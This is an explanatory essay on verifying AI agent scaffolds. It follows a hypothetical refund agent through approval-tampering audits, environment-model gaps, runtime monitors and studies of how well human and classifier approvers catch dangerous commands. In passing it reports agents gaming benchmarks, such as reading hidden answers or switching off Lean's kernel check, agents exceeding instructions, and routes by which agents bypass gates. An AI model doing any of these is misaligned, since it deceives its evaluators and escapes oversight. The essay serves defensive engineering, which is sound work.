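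Li alone designed ShellPlan, assembled the attacks, ran the benchmark and carried out the audits, and the preprint hasn't been peer reviewed. An early prototype without the lists of permitted arguments let through 32 of the 55 argument cases, so the final score of zero on that set partly reflects fixes to known failures. Nobody else can repeat the work for now, because the code and full proofs are not yet public and the paper withholds some details while vendors fix their products. The long list of advisories independently supports the finding that checkers and shells disagree, but ShellPlan's perfect scores still need testing by an outside attacker.

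### Calls that wait for approval

A refund call sent to a person for approval may wait in a queue for hours, and it can change in the meantime. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten software packages for running agents. For eight approval mechanisms, they could measure whether the call that ran was the one approved. Three mechanisms executed only the approved call. One resisted changes made through its normal interface, but not changes made by someone able to write to its stored sessions. In the other four, the arguments could change after approval, for example when another program resumed the paused run. In five mechanisms, restoring an earlier state of the run allowed the call to execute twice on a single approval.

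These results describe the packages as shipped, and a careful team can close several of the gaps. Kodathala and colleagues applied the rule of single interpretation by building a gateway that stores the parsed call, ties the approval to a hash of it, and executes only the stored copy. If the agent later submits different arguments, the hashes differ and nothing runs. They checked this property under three stated hypotheses with Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols.

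*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a monitor that also voids the confirmation if any argument changes. The gate built by Shivakumar and colleagues is stricter. It ties approval to one stored result, so if the agent produces a report again after approval, the old approval doesn't cover the new report, even if the text is identical.

Matching hashes show that two pieces of data are the same, but two programs can still read the same data differently. If the shop hashes the raw text of the call with two amount fields, the hash will match at both ends even though the gate reads 50 and the tool reads 5,000. The gateway should therefore hash the parsed call and forward only that parsed version. Every program that computes the hash must also write the call in exactly the same form. In a Microsoft design that Kodathala and colleagues tested, three of five sample decimal numbers would have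 produced a different hash in a checker written in another programming language. That error is safe because a mismatched hash blocks the call, but it would block legitimate refunds.

### Applying the rule to the refund agent

ShellPlan can check and execute the same plan because both steps happen inside one program. The shop can't do this with its payment provider, which runs its own parser on its own computers. Instead, the shop can parse the model's text once, forward only the parsed call in the restricted form of JSON described above, and prevent later components from editing it. Retry code and plug-ins between the gate and the tool deserve particular scrutiny.

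The shop can then test the remaining boundary the way Li tested the coding agents. In a test account, it sends the gate and the provider the same awkward but harmless calls, with long account numbers, missing fields, decimals and repeated names, and compares the gate's reading with the provider's records. For normal operation, *The Claws in Plain Sight* suggests logging each call as the model generated it, as the monitor enforced it, as the tool executed it, and as the recipient received it. Any difference between the last three versions is a failure of A2. A difference between the first two may be legitimate, if the gate removed something on purpose, or it may be an error such as a rounded account number.

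Even when a command is read the same way at approval and at execution, its effects can differ from those approved. In *Approval Laundering*, a single-author working draft, Wang (2026) set up a software project in which a permitted command also triggered a separately configured script. The agent ran the approved command verbatim, but in 9 of 20 runs doing so changed more than the approval covered. Wang built the project for this test and decided what the approval should cover, so the result doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere.

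*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (2026) reports related limits in a gate that evaluates structured actions and never parses shell text. The gate can't carry a value set in one action over to the next, and it can't resolve a name defined only by the computer's settings.

Wang tried an approval token that ties permission to the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. It made a difference in only one of the 20 runs. The token checks whether the call matches the approval, and in the other runs it did. The extra changes came from a script that was already in the project.

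## Testing the model of the environment against the real one

The script in Wang's project was already part of the environment, so a check on the call itself could not catch it. A proof about a scaffold represents the environment with an environment model, which lists the states the outside world can be in and the transitions between them. For the refund agent, a state could be the total repaid on one order, and the only transition could be the gate allowing a refund of g, which raises the total by g. Assumption A3, that the recorded order state is current, depends on this model, in which nothing else can change the total.

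### What makes a model faithful

Let w be a state of the real world and h(w) its description in the environment model. Here h(w) is a single number, the total repaid. The environment model is faithful if

> (1) h(w) is a starting state of the model for every real starting state w, and
>
> (2) whenever the world can go from w to w′, the model can go from h(w) to h(w′).

A real change that leaves the description the same, such as a customer's new address, needs no counterpart.

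Suppose the engineers have proved that the total stays at or below $500 in every state the environment model can reach. If the world starts in a state that the model includes, and each real step matches a step in the model, then by induction the description of the world always stays within the states covered by the proof and satisfies the rule. The engineers must also check that whenever the description satisfies the rule, the world does too, in the sense the shop cares about. This check is trivial if the description is the real total, but it can fail if the description is cruder.

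Condition (2) requires the environment model to include every real transition, but it also allows transitions that never happen. These extra transitions can make the shop's test stricter than necessary, but they don't weaken the guarantee. For example, cautious engineers might add a transition in which the payment provider pays any refund twice. The test s + g ≤ 500 then no longer guarantees the limit, but s + 2g ≤ 500 does. The stricter test sends every refund above $250 to a person. If the provider never pays twice, people review some refunds unnecessarily, but the guarantee still holds.

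A missing transition is much worse. Once the real environment makes a transition that the model lacks, it may be in a state the model can't reach, and the proof doesn't cover anything that happens from then on.

Extra transitions are harmless only for rules about what must never happen. If the shop wants to prove that a customer can always get a refund that is due, a transition that pays the customer in the model but does not exist in the real environment would make the proof worthless. Lean4Agent's LLMExec assumption has the same weakness, because it requires only that a step can succeed.

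### Two sessions, one order

Suppose the engineers modelled one session at a time, and a customer who is owed $400 opens two chats about the same order.

1. Session A reads "refunded so far: $0".
2. Session B reads "refunded so far: $0".
3. Session A finds that 0 + 400 ≤ 500 and pays $400.
4. Session B finds the same and pays another $400.
5. Session A adds 400 to the zero it read and records $400.
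6. Session B does the same and also records $400.

The customer has $800, but the record shows $400. The gate would still allow another $100, which would bring the real total to $900.

Each session has three steps: read, check and pay, and record. Two sessions can interleave these steps in 6!/(3!·3!) = 20 orders. Only the two orders in which one session finishes before the other starts are safe. In the other 18 (90%), both sessions read zero. Two sessions rarely overlap by chance, so 90% is not the share of such customers who get too much. But a customer who has discovered the flaw can make the sessions overlap on purpose.

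In the one-session model, nothing can happen between reading the total and paying, but in reality the total can rise by $400 in that gap. If the engineers add a second session to the model, the proof fails, and a tool such as Alloy can show them a run that breaks the rule.

They can then repair the gate by having it lock the order, read the total, reserve the new refund and release the lock before paying. If session A reserves $400, session B then finds that another $400 would exceed the $500 limit and sends its request to a person. The lock makes the real checks happen one after another, as they do in the one-session model. But it works only for programs that use it, and refunds that an employee issues on the provider's website bypass it.

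### Usual omissions

Most omissions concern something that can act on the environment without passing through the gate, or something the gate detects too late. The shop should run these tests in a separate copy of its systems, with a test account at the provider.

| Missing from the model | How it could harm the shop | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Other actors | An employee refunds $400 on the provider's website, and the agent refunds another $400 | Match every payment in the provider's records to the scaffold's log, and investigate any that has no match |
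| Stale reads | The gate reads a copy of the order database that is a minute behind | Record a refund in the main database and read it at once through the gate's connection; repeat with copying paused |
| A change between check and use | The customer's bank reverses the original payment just after the gate's check | Pause the scaffold between the check and the payment, change the order, then let the scaffold continue |
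| Credentials wider than the task | The agent's payment key can also pay suppliers | Use the agent's own key to attempt operations that the task doesn't need |
| Network routes thought closed | The agent reaches the provider through a server meant for software updates and bypasses the gate | From inside the agent's environment, try to reach the provider and an outside server by every available route |
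| Shared backups | One command deletes both the order database and its backups, so nobody can restore s | Delete the test data with the agent's key, then try to restore it |

Tests for credentials and network routes should attempt the forbidden action instead of reading the settings, because the settings may be wrong. If an attempt succeeds, the engineers have found a transition missing from the model, but a failed attempt doesn't show that other attempts would fail.

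The shop can also search for omissions that nobody has listed by taking a month of real order histories and checking whether the environment model allows each step from one recorded state to the next. Any step it doesn't allow is a transition missing from the model, whatever caused it. This check finds only steps that have already happened, though, and an attacker will look for others.

#### A measured gap

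In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) provide a rare measurement of how much a formal environment model can miss. They studied how agents cheat on the benchmarks used to score them. They modelled the testing infrastructure in TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and transitions, and calculated which kinds of cheating each security measure prevents. They also checked that an honest run remained possible, because a model in which nothing can happen satisfies every rule that forbids something. They then judged which of 419 recorded episodes of cheating, from 178 task packages, each measure would have made impossible.

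One measure is to score the agent's work in a separate environment. In the formal model, this completely prevents agents from seeing hidden answers, passing undeclared files to the scorer, or supplying the score from a source they control. In the recorded episodes, it removed the route in 82% to 95% of the affected packages, depending on the kind of cheating. (The range includes a fourth kind, tampering with protected files and settings, which the formal model blocks only in part.)

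Zheng and colleagues attribute the remaining cases to the model's "abstraction gap". For example, a mailbox that the agent may search is public in the model, so finding an answer there doesn't count as a leak. The model also represents a submitted file as a single object, without its contents. In one theorem-proving task, the agent's permitted patch switched off Lean's kernel check, and the separate scorer gave an invalid proof full marks. The model includes such steps but represents them as harmless, so the rule holds in the model even when it is broken in the real environment.

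Because the researchers chose packages in which agents had already cheated, and judged the effect of each measure without rerunning the agents, the remaining 5% to 18% is not a general error rate for environment models. The types of omission are more informative than this figure. Blocking outbound network traffic would have removed only about 2% of the routes because most of the cheating was local, so a team that tested only its network restrictions would have missed nearly all of it.

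### How closely simulated environments match real ones

Many teams test agents in simulated environments because breaking live systems is expensive. A simulator is an environment model that runs as a program, and it can have the same gaps as other environment models.

*MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use personal applications, compares simulated and real versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace application. The comparison uses 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. For each one, the researchers worked out the real application's state at the time and gave the simulator the same state. A simulator built from documentation alone returned generic error messages where the real server returned specific codes and formats. The researchers' own simulator, which also used data on how the real tools behave, reproduced the structure of the real replies.

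If the refund agent's real provider returns "already refunded" but the simulator returns only "error", the shop never tests whether its scaffold handles the real response correctly. The Lark comparison still provides little evidence about overlapping sessions, because it deliberately removes differences in other people's activity by starting both versions from the same fixed state.

Customers are harder to simulate. In the benchmark τ-bench, agents serve customers of an airline and a shop, and a language model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customers in 165 tasks. On an index of resemblance from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

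The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that inflates the agent's success rate. Among tasks of similar difficulty, success rates with GPT-5.1 as the customer differed from those with people by about 17 percentage points on average. With GPT-4o the difference was about 10 points, not much more than the 8 points between groups of people. The gap was much wider in communication style, where the best of the main simulators scored 60.8 and people scored 87.4. These simulators date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones won't necessarily be better, because outside the GPT series more capable models were not reliably more realistic customers.

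An unrealistic simulated customer does not affect the proof of the $500 rule, because the customer's words can influence the gate only through the agent's output, which the proof leaves unrestricted. But a real customer who thinks a refund has failed may also open a second chat, which is the transition missing from the one-session model. Testing with a simulated customer who has one conversation and accepts the agent's mistakes will never reveal this omission.

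### Checking the model while the system runs

Engineers who verify cars, aircraft and industrial plants have long had this problem, because their proofs depend on models of physics. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that a safety proof covers the real system only as far as its model is adequate. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) define a good fit much as above, as one where the real system reaches only states that the model can reach. They can't prove this for a physical system, because nobody knows its true behaviour exactly, so they check it step by step while the system runs.

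Their main example is a water tank that must never hold more than m litres. A controller measures the level x at least every ε seconds and chooses a flow f, in litres per second, such that

> −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

A negative flow drains the tank. Even if a positive flow continues for the full ε seconds, the level rises by at most m − x, so the tank can't overflow. The proof assumes water enters only through the valves the controller operates.

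The obvious monitor would check that x ≤ m, but it would raise an alarm only after the tank had overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer check whether the model can explain each new measurement. They start from a formula stating that at least one run of the model leads from the previous state to the current one. A theorem prover then reduces the formula to arithmetic that a computer can check quickly:

> −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x_new = x + f·t, x ≥ 0, x_new ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

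Here t is the time since the last measurement. The prover also shows that whenever this arithmetic condition holds, the model has a matching run, so the original safety proof applies to the step that just happened.

Suppose a 100-litre tank holds 98 litres and ε is 4 seconds. The controller may choose a flow of up to 0.5 litres per second. After 2 seconds at that rate, the tank should hold 99 litres. If the sensor shows 99.6, water is coming from somewhere else, and the monitor detects this before the tank overflows. A practical monitor would allow for waves and imprecise sensors.

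ModelPlex produces three monitors:

- The model monitor compares each measurement with the previous one, as in this example.
- The controller monitor checks a proposed action before it takes effect, and replaces it with a safe one if the model doesn't allow it.
- The prediction monitor checks whether the system could become unsafe before the next measurement if reality departs from the model by up to a stated amount.

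#### Monitors for the refund agent

The shop's gate is already a controller monitor. A model monitor would read the provider's total for the order before each refund and compare it with the previous total plus any refunds the gate has allowed since. This is the readback described earlier, but ModelPlex derives the comparison from the proof, so the engineers don't have to guess which differences matter.

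In the two-session example, the monitor would find $800 where the record shows $400. It would block the further $100, but the excess $300 would already have been paid. In a later paper, *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) explain why late detection matters more for physical systems than for ordinary software. A program can sometimes check the property itself and stop when it fails, but a car can't return to the moment before a collision. They prove that a system can recover from a bad decision if it discards that decision before acting on it. When a departure from the model shows only in the physical effects, their recovery theorem requires the fallback to act at the moment the departure starts. Late detection is also a problem for refunds, because the shop can't count on getting the money back.

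A prediction monitor would leave a margin. Let d be the most that anyone else could pay on the order before the next check. The gate would then allow a refund only if

> s + g + d ≤ 500

If another session could pay $400, the gate could allow at most $100 without approval. The lock is clearly better where the shop can use it, because it reduces that session's contribution to d to zero. If nobody can put a limit on d, no margin is large enough. Mitsch and Platzer similarly assume that reality stays within a known distance of the model, and state that safety guarantees are otherwise impossible.

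#### Observable state and a safe fallback

A monitor needs to measure every quantity that the model changes, and do so often enough. If the provider publishes its totals ten minutes late, the shop compares its record with an old figure. The 2018 paper treats an uncertain measurement as a range and infers hidden quantities from how others change. The shop could likewise assume that the true total lies between the published figure and that figure plus all pending refunds. The monitor also can't detect changes in anything the model leaves out. For example, it would miss the agent emailing the customer list to a stranger, because that doesn't change the order totals.

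When a monitor finds a mismatch, the system needs a safe action to fall back on. In the tank, the verified controller takes over from the unverified one. The refund agent can stop paying and put the request in a queue for a person, which usually causes only a delay. But stopping isn't always safe. An agent that handles exchanges may already have cancelled the replacement when the monitor blocks the refund, leaving the customer with neither. The engineers should check that stopping is safe at every point where a monitor could interrupt the agent. Mitsch and Platzer recommend revising the model if the monitor raises many alarms.

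### World models for an open environment

Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme proposed in 2024, would extend this kind of proof to AI systems far more powerful than a refund agent. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* summarises the programme as having three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the system safe according to both. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects everything outside it, including what the designers are unsure about. For a machine that makes DNA to order, the world model would have to predict whether a requested sequence could harm people.

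The speaker objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

A commenter on the forum post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* illustrates the objection with the example of proving that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in some old database server on the internet through a series of ordinary requests. The proof would need to cover all the software the program might reach, including bugs that nobody has found. The commenter accepts that proofs can establish how a program behaves, but sees no way to prove that it is harmless to everything else. Harmlessness to biological systems would be even harder to prove, because we don't have source code for them.

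The commenter was replying to Steve Omohundro, one of the programme's authors, who had argued that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems because they can design systems to be verifiable. Omohundro also argued that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everyday events, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. Another commenter replied that those models rarely follow from the fundamental laws. Engineers mostly rely on measurements and build in large margins against effects they can't model.

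Defenders of the programme also point out that a world model needn't be accurate in every detail to support a guarantee, and that monitors can check for signs that the model is wrong. The definition of faithfulness supports the first point, because it allows a crude model as long as the model includes everything that can happen. An engineer's safety margin is a way of including more possibilities. So it isn't enough to object that every model is inaccurate.

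The database example is a stronger objection because it concerns transitions missing from the model. A designer could include them all by having the model allow anything to happen on other people's computers, but then no useful safety property would be provable. Omohundro's approach works where one owner can close off the environment, as the shop does when it locks an order and removes every other way to pay. It doesn't work for harm that spreads through systems whose owners haven't agreed to such a design.

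Omohundro described his own aim more narrowly, as protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI, and expected AI to make verified designs fast and cheap to produce. That would help, but it wouldn't show that a model matches the real environment. When another commenter suggested that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in secret, Omohundro agreed that the problem was potentially huge. His long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, which is a much larger assumption about the environment than the shop's.

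## Measuring how well people review approval requests

The refund agent's last assumption, A4, is that a person read each approved request and decided to pay it. Testing the tools, the call and the environment model does not test A4. The proof treats a recorded approval as authorisation, so it depends on A4 being true of every approved refund, including the fortieth in an hour.

The shop needs slightly more than A4, because a reviewer can read a fraudulent request carefully and still be fooled. The right measure is therefore the catch rate, the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer blocks. Careless approvals and honest mistakes both lower it.

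### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

Approval rates are much easier to obtain than catch rates, because any log of decisions contains them. Let d be the share of requests that are dangerous, c the catch rate, and f the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. Then

> approval rate = (1 − d)(1 − f) + d(1 − c)

When few requests are dangerous, a reviewer's approval rate hardly depends on how many of the dangerous ones they catch. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and two reviewers each refuse 30 requests, so both approve 97%. One refuses all 10 dangerous requests, plus 20 harmless ones that contain ordinary mistakes. The other refuses 30 at random and will probably catch none of the dangerous ones.

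Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many users click by reflex. It also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which would explain a high approval rate even if users were careful. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The rate may have risen because people became less careful or because the agent proposed fewer objectionable commands.

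Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but they may reject a plan because they want a different design. The high rejection rate therefore doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

The figures on standing permissions are more worrying, because nobody reviews the calls these permissions cover. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules are very broad. For example, a rule that allows anything starting with "python" in practice allows almost any command. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always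 allow" reduces fatigue but silently widens what the system trusts. If the refund agent's gate accepted a standing permission as an approval, A4 would be false for every refund the permission covered.

In a survey of about 200 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than the others for six of seven action types. Drawing on interviews, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

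### Anthropic's experiment

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study but were not told which behaviour it measured. They worked in an environment built for the study, and partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, but it never ran.

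The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, which uses a classifier built on a language model to decide whether a call may run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

A person who didn't read approval requests would refuse dangerous commands no more often than other commands. In production, users refuse 3% of all prompts. Comparing the testers with this figure is rough because they were different people, but it suggests that some testers were reading the prompts at the start and hardly any were after 50 prompts.

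Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different testers rather than the same ones as they tired. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, some of the fall may be because quick clickers made up a larger share of the testers who reached the fiftieth prompt. The post doesn't report the two groups' sizes or whether the vendor randomized the position of the dangerous command.

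#### What the person adds

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved and allowed six that people blocked. The rest of the table can be calculated from these counts. People blocked 143 commands, and the classifier allowed six of those, so both blocked 137. Subtracting 137, 800 and 6 from 1,053 leaves 110 that neither blocked.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
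|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier can stop a command, together they stop 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Human review adds even less to the classifier than you would expect from people's 13.6% catch rate. People caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but would have caught about 16 if their errors were independent of the classifier's. The commands that got past the classifier probably also looked less alarming to people. However, the post doesn't give the number of different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, one or two of them could account for all 116 misses.

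The table also assumes that the person reviews every prompt. If the classifier handled routine calls and sent only doubtful ones to a person, that person would be less tired and might catch more than six of the 116. Anthropic's experiment didn't test this arrangement.

#### How far to trust the result

Anthropic tested its own product and reported the result in a post announcing that the product would become the default. The post doesn't list the test commands. If they resembled the cases the classifier was built to block, 89% overstates its performance. The post also gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic employees, so indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the 89%.

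The testers had little reason to protect code that wasn't theirs, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Developers working on their own projects might therefore do better. But the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should both have helped. I don't think anyone can tell from the published data which effect is larger.

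Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, the sample contained only flagged sessions, and a model graded them.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour. He noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands and asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with the testers.

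A gap of 75 points is hard to explain away entirely, so the result is decent evidence that people review long streams of routine shell commands badly. It is much weaker evidence about how well a shop employee reviews refund requests if they decide a dozen a day and are accountable for the money.

### Rare dangers, repeated warnings and automation bias

Other experiments have found much higher catch rates, but a much larger share of their requests was dangerous. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt blocked 45% of the unsafe actions and 8% of the harmless ones, with a median decision time of 16.3 seconds. A display that spelled out the consequences raised the catch rate to 76%, but the median decision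 time was 33.2 seconds.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Not every approval was a mistake, since 30 of them approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The group blocked 68% of the other six.

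In the approval studies, people blocked 45% to 60% of bad actions when those made up two-fifths to half of the requests, and 13.6% when there was only one in a whole session. This fits research on rare targets, which finds that people who screen luggage or medical images tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The approval studies differ in too many other ways to show that rarity caused the gap. Still, a dangerous refund may be one request in thousands, so a catch rate from an experiment where half the requests are dangerous will probably be too optimistic for the shop.

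Yan also tested letting a model handle the easy cases. In a second group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to a person, including all seven excessive ones. People spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8, but they approved 46% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the first group, a difference that could easily be chance. Cutting the number of prompts nearly in half did not visibly improve people's decisions, although 18 actions are too few to cause much fatigue.

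A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions that those rules sent back to them. Yan estimates that this group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided on every action. Writing rules in advance can reduce an approver's work only if the rules allow or forbid actions without asking the approver again.

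Repeated warnings have also often worked poorly. Hossain and colleagues, summarising older research, write that few people read or understand the permission screens shown when they install an app, and that people accept consent dialogs by habit when the dialogs look familiar. How well a warning works depends strongly on its design.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested three kinds of warning on 303 people who used agents for realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. An attack had compromised every agent. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. With a single disclaimer at the start, participants noticed a problem 8.6% of the time. A reminder beside every reply raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. These comparisons are uncertain because the paper gives two conflicting sets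 of group sizes. Participants also had no approval decision to make, so the study measures whether people notice a problem while they are busy with something else.

Li and colleagues' preferred explanation includes automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check its output too little. In the survey before the tasks, 97% of participants reported moderate to high trust in AI systems to do tasks correctly. Technical professionals noticed problems 6.8% of the time under the weakest warning, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. The paper presents this as evidence that expertise can make people more vulnerable. The groups are too small to support that claim, but there is also no evidence in these results that hiring experts would fix A4.

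### Measuring a team's own catch rate

None of these figures measures how good the shop's own reviewers are. The shop can measure this by seeding the approval queue with test requests that a reviewer ought to refuse.

1. Take real, harmless requests and change one thing in each, such as the amount, the customer or the evidence of damage. The list of possible losses from the tool specifications is a good source of ideas.
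2. Have a second person confirm that a reviewer should refuse each test, and that the approval screen shows enough to tell.
3. Add the tests to the ordinary queue at random times on every shift. Point them at a test account, so that approving one pays nobody.
4. Record each decision, how long it took, and how many requests the reviewer had already handled in that sitting.
5. Record how often the reviewer refuses ordinary requests too, because someone who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate.

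Anthropic's vendor changed only the text on the screen, and the actual pending command was harmless. The shop shouldn't copy this in its live system, because it would have to build a way to show reviewers something other than the real call, and an attacker could use that to disguise a dangerous call.

The reviewers should know that tests happen but not when. The shop should tell them promptly when they miss one and not use the results to punish anyone, or they will learn to spot tests instead of bad refunds.

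#### How many tests

With n tests and a catch rate of c, the 95% margin of error is roughly

> ± 1.96 √(c(1 − c)/n)

If the catch rate is about 50%, the margin is ten percentage points with 100 tests and five with 400. The formula is unreliable for very high catch rates, where it is easier to calculate how many tests in a row a reviewer must catch. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 95% would catch 59 in a row with probability 0.95^59, or just under 5%. So 59 catches without a miss support a claim of "at least 95%", and a claim of "at least 99%" requires 299.

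Suppose the shop's reviewers decide 50 refunds a day, and the shop adds one test each working day. It needs about 12 weeks to run 59 tests and more than a year to run 299. It can detect a low catch rate sooner. If reviewers miss ten of the first 20 tests, their true catch rate is very probably below 75%, and the shop can act on that within a month.

Detecting fatigue takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as Anthropic's, from 17% to 5%, the shop would need about 100 tests early in a sitting and 100 late in one. It should also look at each reviewer separately, because treating many decisions by the same people as independent overstates the precision, as Hossain and colleagues note of their own data.

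Seeding changes what it measures, because it makes bad requests more common. If one request in 50 is a test but only one in 5,000 is a real fraud, reviewers will find something to refuse far more often, and may stay more alert. In that case, the measured catch rate applies only while the tests continue. The simplest solution is to keep running the tests, so that reviewers face real frauds under the same conditions as in the measurement and any extra alertness helps catch them.

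#### Time and load

Decision times are useful mainly for detecting approvals that can't have been genuine. Nobody can read a refund request, an order history and a customer's message in two seconds. A slow decision is much weaker evidence that the reviewer read the request, since they may have been doing something else. Yan's second group took longer over each prompt without blocking more.

Reading time also limits how many requests a reviewer can handle. Hossain's volunteers needed 33 seconds per request with the fuller display. At that rate, 40 requests an hour would take 22 minutes, which a reviewer could perhaps manage. A developer who gets 300 prompts a day would spend more than two and a half hours reading them, which is hard to imagine anyone doing for long.

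None of these studies establishes a safe number of requests per sitting. The shop could set its first limit well below 50 requests, the point by which Anthropic's testers were blocking almost nothing, and adjust it as its own results come in. When reviewers reach the limit, the remaining requests should wait or go to someone else. Approving them automatically after a delay would make A4 false when the team is busiest.

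A reviewer's attention is therefore limited, and several of the earlier repairs use more of it. The stricter test for double payments, the "unknown" refunds after a time-out and the fraud score all send more requests to a person, so the shop should count the extra requests before adopting these repairs.

### When a classifier replaces the person

Companies have started to take the person out of this step. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the default on every plan from version 2.1.283. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar option. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a separate agent that approves or denies actions at the sandbox boundary. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, only the reviewer changes, while the sandbox, the approval policy and the limits on files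 and network access stay the same. Any theorem that relies on those limits alone therefore still holds.

Removing the person lowers the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points in Anthropic's table, but theorems that mention approval no longer hold. The property "a person decided to pay every refund above $500" becomes false on the first such refund. The shop can still prove that every refund above $500 passed the classifier. To derive a claim about money from that, it would have to replace A4 with the assumption that the classifier blocks every refund the shop wouldn't want, and that assumption is already known to be false.

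A manager who approves a refund is authorising it, whereas a classifier can only infer from other evidence whether somebody has authorised an action. Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the results that tools return, so arguments from the agent and instructions on a hostile web page can't reach it directly. On 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions, it missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

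This is a bad fit for the refund agent because its "user" is the customer, and a classifier that looks for consent in the customer's messages will find many instances of it. As with CaMeL, the shop would have to supply its own policy as the source of authority.

Miss rates also vary widely with the task. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that deliberately left the target or the scope unclear. It missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because it doesn't send edits to files inside the project to the classifier. Those edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed anything. Of the actions that the classifier judged, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say that their tasks differ too much from ordinary use to contradict Anthropic's 17%. The 70.3% figure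 is probably more relevant to an operator whose staff give vague instructions.

A classifier that reads only the command can also miss harm in the program the command starts. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe version with the same command and a harmless tool. In auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When the researchers replaced auto mode's classifier with an approver that also saw what the command had done in a trial run, harm fell to 6.9%, and the approver blocked only 2% of the safe versions. They used a different company's model as the classifier, so the 62.7% figure doesn't measure the product Anthropic ships. A person who sees only the command would have the same difficulty.

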